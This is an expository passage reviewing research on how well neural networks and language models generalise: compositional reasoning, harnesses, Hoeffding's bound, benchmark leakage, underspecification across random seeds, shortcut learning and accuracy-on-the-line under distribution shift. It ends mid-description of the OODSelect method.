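*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented problems such as long multiplication as graphs, in which each intermediate result depends on earlier ones. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. The paper argued that transformers succeed mostly by matching parts of a problem's graph to parts they saw in training. The first SCAN results suggested the same explanation. It applies to the network alone, without a calculator or any other tool.

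*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates, so that names and numbers could vary while the solution method stayed the same. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, though the best models of the time lost very little accuracy. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, which asks how many kiwis a boy picked over three days, some models subtracted five kiwis that were described as a little smaller than average. The remark misleads models in the same way as the cues in SpuriVerse, because numbers in a school problem nearly always belong in the calculation.

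Irrelevant remarks still mislead more recent models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam, and adding a red herring lowered average accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. Requesting an explanation raised accuracy on the unaltered problems to 62.2%. The overall average of 52.5% implies about 49% for altered problems with an explanation, so explaining did not reduce the red herring's effect. Answers were about as stable over five rounds with the red herring as without it, so repeating the question would not have exposed the errors. The weakest model got 27.4% of the unaltered problems right and the strongest 83.4%, so the averages are a poor guide to how well the best models would handle a red herring.

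*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could increase gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small puzzles and fell to zero for larger ones, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, the models also began to reason less as the puzzles got harder.

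A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the test had penalised models for things other than faulty reasoning. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The test required models to write out every move, and the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have counted as correct. Models did well when asked to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi.

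The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles. Output limits explain less, because models were already failing on towers whose solutions would have fitted. But such failures do not show that a model lacks the rule. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete all 1,023 moves in only 36% of attempts. The original test measured whether a reasoning model can carry out a long procedure without a slip. The program-writing test measured whether it can state the procedure, which is all a system needs to do if it can run the program.

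### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Researchers have asked whether this teaches models new combinations of skills or only strengthens old ones.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and the target 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained small versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on puzzles with three and four numbers. The trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers in at least one of 32 tries, and 41% to 45% of those with six. This shows that the models could solve longer puzzles than those they were trained on, though one success in 32 tries is a lenient standard.

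A longer puzzle may need only more of the same steps, so the researchers also tested new structures of a familiar length. They removed every puzzle of the form A/B + C from the training data, and all four-number puzzles that extend it, such as A/B + C + D. The smallest model still learned to solve such puzzles. Before this training, it could already write expressions of this form but almost never used them for the right puzzle, so it probably learned to tell when they apply.

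Some structures remained hard. For four-number solutions with a division at the top level, the smallest model's answers were right 88% of the time when each side of the division contained two numbers, 77% when the first side contained three, and 61% when the second side contained three, as in A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues think the last kind is hardest because a model writes from left to right and must commit to the division before working out the divisor. The differences were smaller in the largest model.

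In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one group of models on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, and another group on sequences of operations. The models trained on single operations got better at these but improved little or not at all on sequences. Those trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was greatest in tasks that split into branches and then merge the results. In these tasks, every model was nearly perfect on single operations, but those trained only on single operations fell to almost zero on the longer combined tasks.

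The researchers explain this with a bound on the chance of failure, P(failure) ≤ C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single operations in training and C measures how much more often situations occur in the full task than in that training. C is at least as large as the number of steps, so with an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the bound on the failure rate is at least 30%. The bound is higher if the task leads to situations that are rare in single-operation training, such as a half-built structure with an odd shape. Branching tasks can include choices that never arise in single operations, in which case even perfect accuracy on those operations does not guarantee any level of accuracy on the full task.

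Training on sequences carried over to longer sequences and differently shaped data, but brought only modest gains on tasks that required skills outside the training, such as working in several dimensions or extracting a formal problem from a story about medical appointments. Together with the Countdown results, this suggests that reinforcement learning can make a network considerably better at recombining skills it has practised combining, but does little to teach it a skill it lacks. Both studies tested models that write out their reasoning, on their own rather than as part of a larger system, and all the models were much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

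### Harnesses

A harness is the program that selects the text a language model receives at each step, runs the code the model writes, and passes the results back. Many harnesses add each step to a record and give the model the whole record every time. On a long task, the input soon looks unlike anything in the model's training data.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that avoids this, called a Recursive Language Model. If the task is to count how many of 10,000 messages are spam, it could work as follows:

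1. The harness stores the messages outside the model's input.
2. The model receives the question and writes a program that cuts the messages into small batches.
3. The program sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model, with the question of which messages are spam.
4. The program adds up the answers, and the model reports the total.

Each copy receives only a short question of a familiar kind, even when the whole task is far longer than any in training. Zhang and colleagues call this property "locally in-distribution".

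Researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the Recursive Language Model harness, rewards on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. Without the harness, the model often earned more on the short training tasks, but much of that gain did not carry over to the long ones. Anyone who had validated both setups on short tasks might therefore have chosen the wrong one.

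The factor of 64 comes from a single task, finding particular passages in a very long text. The model trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) and was then tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. This task suits a program especially well, since the code that searches a short text can also search a long one. A simpler harness without copies of the model also did well. Calling copies mattered more in tasks that required reading and judging every item, such as sorting questions by type. In those tasks, the training and test lengths differed by a factor of four to eight.

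The approach also transferred between subjects. A model that had learned to sort questions by type did well at identifying spam, because both tasks consist of labelling many items and combining the labels. A model using a more conventional harness, which also let it call copies of itself, did worse on tasks of this kind. It had learned habits that work on short texts but fail on long ones, such as reading a fixed number of excerpts.

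These results are about whole systems, in which ordinary code does much of the combining. A loop in a program treats the ten-thousandth batch exactly as it treats the first, a kind of guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a symbolic system could offer. Zhang and colleagues therefore call such harnesses neurosymbolic. The network still has to recognise which program suits the task and answer every small question correctly. The researchers checked its answers to the small questions where they had the right answers, and found accuracy similarly high in training and testing.

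### Consistency on easy questions

A model that has learned a general rule should apply it every time, even when the details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers gave each model one question at a time and let it reason before answering, but provided no tools or harness, so the scores measure models rather than systems.

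The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and each could find the right answer for every family of variants within a few tries. When they had to be right on every try and every variant, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest models fell much further, and the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right every time reached 80 percentage points.

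Some of this fall follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The combined score does not distinguish random errors from consistent failure on one variant, and only consistent failure would resemble the failures on SCAN. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Many of the remaining errors may therefore come from misreading the picture rather than from failing to combine what the model had read correctly.

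Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions in May and June 2026 from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the six months before the launch. For someone using a model, the kind of error matters as much as the rate, because a harness that repeats a question and compares the answers could catch many random slips but would miss an error the model makes every time.

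## What does a held-out score guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The stars-and-moons network and the recurrent networks on SCAN's random split had high held-out scores, and those scores were accurate in that the networks would have done about as well on further examples from the same source. Under certain assumptions, statistical theory guarantees this for any model and gives the margin of error.

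### Hoeffding's bound

Suppose that a finished model has a true error rate R, the share of mistakes it would make on an unlimited supply of examples from one distribution. A test on n of these examples gives a measured error rate R̂. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by e or more:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ e) ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

A tester who wants this chance to be at most d can set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for n:

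n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, ln(2/d) is about 3.69 and 2e² is 0.0002, so about 18,450 examples are enough. With that many, the tester has at least a 95% chance of measuring the error rate to within one percentage point.

| Margin of error | Examples for 95% confidence | Examples for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 740 | about 1,520 |
| 1 point | about 18,450 | about 38,000 |
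| 0.1 points | about 1.84 million | about 3.8 million |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, but raising the confidence level takes comparatively few more. The formula does not depend on the number of weights in the model, and using it does not require understanding how the model works. The bound is cautious because it covers every model and every distribution. If a model is right 99% of the time, 18,450 examples are usually enough to measure its accuracy to within about 0.15 percentage points.

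The 95% is a probability over possible draws of the test set. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the guarantee therefore holds only before anyone draws the examples. A tester who happens to draw an unrepresentative set will get a misleading score, with no sign that it is misleading.

A guarantee like this is much harder to get from the training examples, because training fits the model to them. Statistical learning theory provides one if the learner picks its rule from a sufficiently limited class. But Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, stresses that this guarantee is relative to the class: the chosen rule will probably be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the class, but even the best may be inaccurate. Grote and colleagues add that the theory is of little use for deep networks, which can fit even random noise.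 Confidence in a network's accuracy therefore rests mainly on the held-out test.

Hoeffding's bound applies to that test under three assumptions:

- The model is fixed. If engineers retrain or update it after the test, the bound no longer covers the model in use.
- The test examples had no influence on the model, either through training or by helping someone choose between versions.
- The test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and future cases come from the same distribution.

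These conditions are close to those Freiesleben and Zezulka set for treating a test score as an estimate of expected error. The bound also applies only to error measured against the test's answers. If one of those answers is wrong, a model's correct response counts as an error.

### Reused and leaked test sets

Choosing the best of many models on one test set can produce a high score by luck. If 1,000 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably score about 66%, even though each has a true accuracy of 50%. On 10,000 questions, the best would score only about 51.6%.

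If the tester fixes k models in advance, replacing ln(2/d) with ln(2k/d) in the formula covers all of them at once. For 1,000 models, a margin of one point requires about 53,000 examples, less than three times as many as for one model. But developers usually look at a score and change the model in response. The later models then depend on the test set, so this correction no longer applies.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) measured how much harm such reuse does in practice. It studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores the teams see throughout, and a private part that decides the final ranking. If teams had adapted their models to the peculiarities of the public part, their private scores would have been lower than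 their public ones.

The competitions' public and private test scores usually agreed closely. Where overfitting may have occurred, it typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though one competition received more than 35,000 entries. Three of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy were clear exceptions. One had only 90 public test examples, and in another the public and private test data came from different distributions. The third had about 4,000 examples, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the examples were not independent samples of the population.

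This is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set does little damage. It does not cover leaks, because Kaggle kept the test answers secret. Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such leaks in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the answer all matched the original. One model reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble". HumanEval, in the table below, is a set of programming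 problems.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted averages do not measure what the models can do, because a model loses the mark for a leaked question even if it could have solved it anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to 3.7%, which is probably far too low. The method also misses leaks that a model does not reproduce word for word. Neither the original nor the adjusted scores have the guarantee of a held-out test, so only new questions could show how accurate these models are.

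Leaks also affect tests of models that work as agents. SWE-bench Verified, which many companies have used to measure progress in programming, contains 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark. It also audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), such as tests that rejected correct solutions. An excellent programmer might therefore have failed about a sixth of the benchmark.

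*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated two earlier studies of coding agents. When the researchers altered 89 programming tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorised solutions would explain this, but the altered tasks may also have been harder. The evidence for Kimi is more direct on another benchmark, where its output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts suggest a leak but don't prove it, because an automatic judge made them and a capable model could guess some of the requirements.

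### A model that uses only a cue

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. A model with 99% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases. The tester can score that group separately, but a test set of 18,450 examples would contain only about 185 of its members, so the margin of error for the group would be ten percentage points instead of one.

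The average can also be high because of a shortcut. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels, and an irrelevant cue agrees with the correct label in 99.5% of cases. A model that uses only the cue scores 99.5%. If someone then uses it where the cue and the label are unrelated, it will be right 50% of the time.

Hoeffding's bound still holds here, since it covers only cases from the original distribution. A test set of a million examples from that distribution would measure the 99.5% more precisely. But it would still support only the prediction that the model will be right 99.5% of the time on more data of the same kind, and it would not reveal the 50%.

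The test set contains evidence of the shortcut, but the overall score doesn't show it. The cue and the label conflict in about 92 of the 18,450 examples. The model that uses only the cue gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A second model, which uses the intended feature and makes random errors in 0.5% of cases, also makes about 92 mistakes and so has the same score, but probably at most one or two of its mistakes are among those conflicting examples.

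Someone examining the first model's errors might therefore discover the shortcut. This is easier if the cue is visible, like a watermark in a photograph, than if it is a faint pattern that people do not notice. If the cue agreed with the label in every case, the test set would contain no exceptions to reveal the shortcut.

The same arithmetic shows that a small difference in held-out score can hide a large difference in accuracy elsewhere. Let a be a model's accuracy where cue and label agree, and b its accuracy where they conflict. Its held-out accuracy is 0.995a + 0.005b, and its accuracy in a new setting where cue and label are unrelated is 0.5a + 0.5b. Suppose a is 100% for two models, but b is 0% for the first and 100% for the second. The first scores 99.5% on the held-out data and 50% in the new setting, while the second scores 100% on both. A held-out test with a one-point margin of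 error might not detect any difference between them.

### One score, many models

A single training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a procedure underspecified. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

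Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Yet the first version predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. Both fit the early case numbers equally well, so a program that fits the model to those numbers may return either, depending on where it starts its search.

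To find out whether neural networks have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues used the following protocol:

1. Train the same network on the same data several times, changing only the random seed. This number determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the training examples.
2. Check that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores.
3. Give every model stress tests, each of which probes a required behaviour that the held-out score does not check, such as recognising objects in blurred pictures.
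4. Compare the spread of the results. If the stress-test scores vary much more than the held-out scores, the data and the held-out test have left that behaviour undetermined.

A small spread does not prove the opposite, because changing the seed produces only a few of the models that would fit the data.

#### Images

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million pictures. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet pictures and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

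| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's held-out score did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted pictures. But the seed explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, and the copies typically differed from the average on pixelated pictures by only two or three points.

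Copies with nearly the same accuracy also made different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary held-out pictures.

#### Medical images

The team made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their initial weights for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images compared with 3,712), but sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also differed markedly in calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies) on the new camera, although they had been almost identical on the familiar ones.

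The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. The researchers compared ten copies of it on patients with different skin types. The variation between copies was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four types they analysed (p = 0.03). Chance alone would produce at least one result this strong in four such tests about one time in nine. The researchers call these results exploratory.

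#### Text

The team trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on its standard test. Their scores varied far more on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on overlapping words, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07. A HANS result therefore applies to one trained model, and another BERT trained the same way may rely on word overlap much more or much less.

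The models also varied in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, which was to rate how similar two sentences are, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for other professions and correlated the preferences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although all of them did about equally well on the task itself. In another task, which was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models could score well without relying strongly on stereotypes, but nothing in the training procedure reliably prevented that reliance.

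#### Speech in 2026

Models newer than BERT and ResNet-50 show the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six different seeds. The six models' word error rates (roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred words spoken) differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings and by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings.

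Common Voice is harder, which leaves more room for variation. To adjust for this, the researchers divided the standard deviation on each test by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on the easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains only part of the difference. A larger version of the model, trained with three seeds, showed a smaller effect, with spans of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

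The model with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. This illustrates how poorly the held-out score predicted performance there, but with six models it would happen by chance one time in six, so it is not evidence that better held-out scores lead to worse results elsewhere.

All six models started from identical weights, so the differences must have arisen during fine-tuning. The seed determined the order of the examples and which parts of the network dropout temporarily switched off during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers trained without dropout. The order of the examples is therefore the most likely cause, though the researchers did not rule out small differences in how the hardware did the calculations.

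These results also show that a margin of error does not cover the differences between training runs. On a third collection of recordings, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group. The standard 95% interval for one model's error rate on this group was 1.76 points wide, but the six models' error rates spanned 4.68 points. Like Hoeffding's bound, the interval covers only the chance involved in drawing the test sample for one finished model. Someone who compares two designs using one model of each may therefore be seeing only the effect of the seed.

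Training on 960 hours of more varied speech made the differences between demographic groups vary less from seed to seed, but did not eliminate this variation. Adding only more clean recordings, from 100 to 460 hours, increased it.

### A common account of both failures

Shortcuts and failures to combine familiar parts can arise in the same way. The training data fit several rules, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. On a held-out test, the expected scores of two rules can differ by no more than the share of cases in which their answers differ. For the stars and moons, shape and position gave the same answer in every picture, so a held-out test could not distinguish them. On SCAN's random split, combining remembered fragments gave nearly the same answers as applying the rules of the language.

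Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, provide the best evidence for this account, because their experiment involves both failures. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. English follows the hierarchical rule, but every question in the training data and the held-out test fitted both.

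The hierarchical rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", whereas the linear rule turns it into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The linear rule is a shortcut, and a network that uses it fails on a new arrangement of familiar words.

The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every statement had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The copied statements changed which rule the networks tended to learn, even though they contained no examples of how to form a question and so did not show which rule was right. Every network scored 100% on the held-out test in both cases.

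With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the outcome also depended on the seed. Some networks settled on one rule and scored either 100% or 0% on the sentences that distinguish the two rules. Others never settled, and their scores on those sentences fluctuated during training while their held-out scores remained steady. The language was artificial and had only 72 words, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

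Random seeds also affect results on other abstract tasks. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. In the two set-ups that generalised best, one or two of the five training runs did much worse than the others on all three out-of-distribution tests, although the runs differed only in how the training examples were grouped and ordered. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained many recurrent networks on tasks that combine simple lookup tables. A small proportion found partly compositional solutions, so the architecture allowed such solutions but training seldom reached them.

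The account does not fit every shortcut. In Colored MNIST, colour predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, so the two rules would not get the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures and contrast them with underspecification. In one of their examples, a network learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show. If so, the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink, and a developer who trained a thousand networks and kept the one with the best held-out score would be selecting for the shortcut. On SCAN, the intended rules are right in every case, so no shortcut can score higher than they do.

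The two failures also differ in what the test set can reveal. An imperfect shortcut leaves exceptions in a random held-out sample, such as the 92 in the example above. If a whole family of combinations is missing from the data, a random split puts none of them in the test set, so inspecting the model's errors cannot reveal the problem and someone has to write new examples to find it.

The account also assumes that the network could have learned the intended rule. This is reasonable for the stars and moons, since networks can learn to recognise shapes, but less certain for rules about combinations. Lake and Baroni's networks all failed SCAN's "jump" test in much the same way, so retraining with new seeds and looking for differences would have missed this failure.

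Some models fail on long problems even though they follow the intended rule. For example, a model whose only errors in the Tower of Hanoi are occasional slips follows the same rule on short and long puzzles. A held-out test on short puzzles would correctly measure its accuracy on those, but we shouldn't expect the same score on long puzzles, where it has more chances to slip.

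## Does accuracy on held-out data predict accuracy elsewhere?

Hoeffding's bound does not apply to data from a new source, but a held-out score could still predict accuracy there well. Researchers have checked this by testing hundreds of models on data from both the original source and new ones, then comparing the scores.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs of a similar age from the same website, Flickr, and paid crowd workers to pick out those showing a given category. They then chose 10,000 photographs that workers had selected about as often as the original ones.

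Every model did worse on the new photographs. ImageNet accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which was about five years of progress at the time. But the ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
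| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance cannot explain the fall, since a test of 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one point. Researchers had also reused the original test set heavily and may have fitted their models to its peculiarities. If so, the most recent models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, each extra point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7. This agrees with the Kaggle results, though it does not exclude a loss that affected every model equally.

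The choice of photographs mattered much more. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool and checked the labels by hand. In the set described above, workers had selected the average photograph for its category 73% of the time, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In the second set, the selection rate was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third set used the photographs that workers had selected most often, with a rate of 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

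Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later showed that the matching procedure was statistically biased. After they remeasured the selection rates and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy they started from remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore probably came from unintentionally choosing harder photographs.

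### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similar regularity across many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on data from elsewhere against its accuracy on held-out data. In many cases the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern now known as accuracy-on-the-line.

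The axes use the probit scale instead of percentages. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Probits have no limits, so they avoid the bend that any trend in percentages shows near 0 and 100, where the scale stops.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose that every classifier has a skill, that the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve, and that the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. Accuracies on the two test sets then satisfy

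probit(new) = u × probit(old) + v

where u depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and v on how much harder the new pictures are on average. If the new pictures are harder but equally varied, with u = 1 and v = −0.4, an accuracy of 97.7% becomes 94.5%, 84.1% becomes 72.6% and 50% becomes 34.5%. Better classifiers lose fewer points, as they tended to on both rebuilt test sets. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

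The table shows how well a line fitted the scores for some of the shifts Miller and colleagues studied. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
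| Wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | Cameras at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

In the cases examined closely, longer training, different training settings and more examples from the same source moved models along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy elsewhere, but not off it. Where such a line holds, someone who raises held-out accuracy can expect accuracy elsewhere to rise too.

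Accuracy can change even when the scores fall on a straight line. All three rebuilt ImageNet test sets gave straight lines, but average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it. Fitting u and v requires scores for several models on labelled data from the new setting, not just held-out scores. The ranking is reliable only for models whose scores clearly differ, and a line for one kind of model may not suit another. For example, the wildlife models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch.

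### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on new data for Camelyon17. In this dataset, models look for tumours in images of tissue, and the new data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital.

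Their theory of why lines form suggests when to expect such failures. It treats each class as a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat cut between the clouds. If the new setting moves the clouds in a random direction, the movement hardly affects any of the classifiers, because two independent directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The remaining changes, in the clouds' spread and separation, affect every classifier in the same predictable way.

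The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models. A change in a cue that many models use as a shortcut would violate this condition, so the theory gives no reason to expect a line in the cases where shortcuts do the most harm.

Higher held-out accuracy sometimes goes with lower accuracy elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten Camelyon17 networks trained with different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, and the pattern became obvious only when the researchers added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found the same inverse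 relationship, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets, including the waterbirds.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the held-out scores were nearly equal, the scores at the new hospital varied widely, and the reversal was no longer visible. A study that keeps only the models with the best held-out scores has the same problem, as does a developer who uses the held-out score to decide when to stop training. On the waterbirds, the stopping point with the best held-out score often did not have the best score on the new data.

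### Opposite trends within one average

A line for a whole test set can also conceal a large group of examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the original data, varying their architecture, pretraining and settings.
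2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data.
3. Record, for every model and every example from the new setting, whether the model got it right.
4. Fix a number of examples, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the lowest (ideally most negative) correlation with held-out accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen number.
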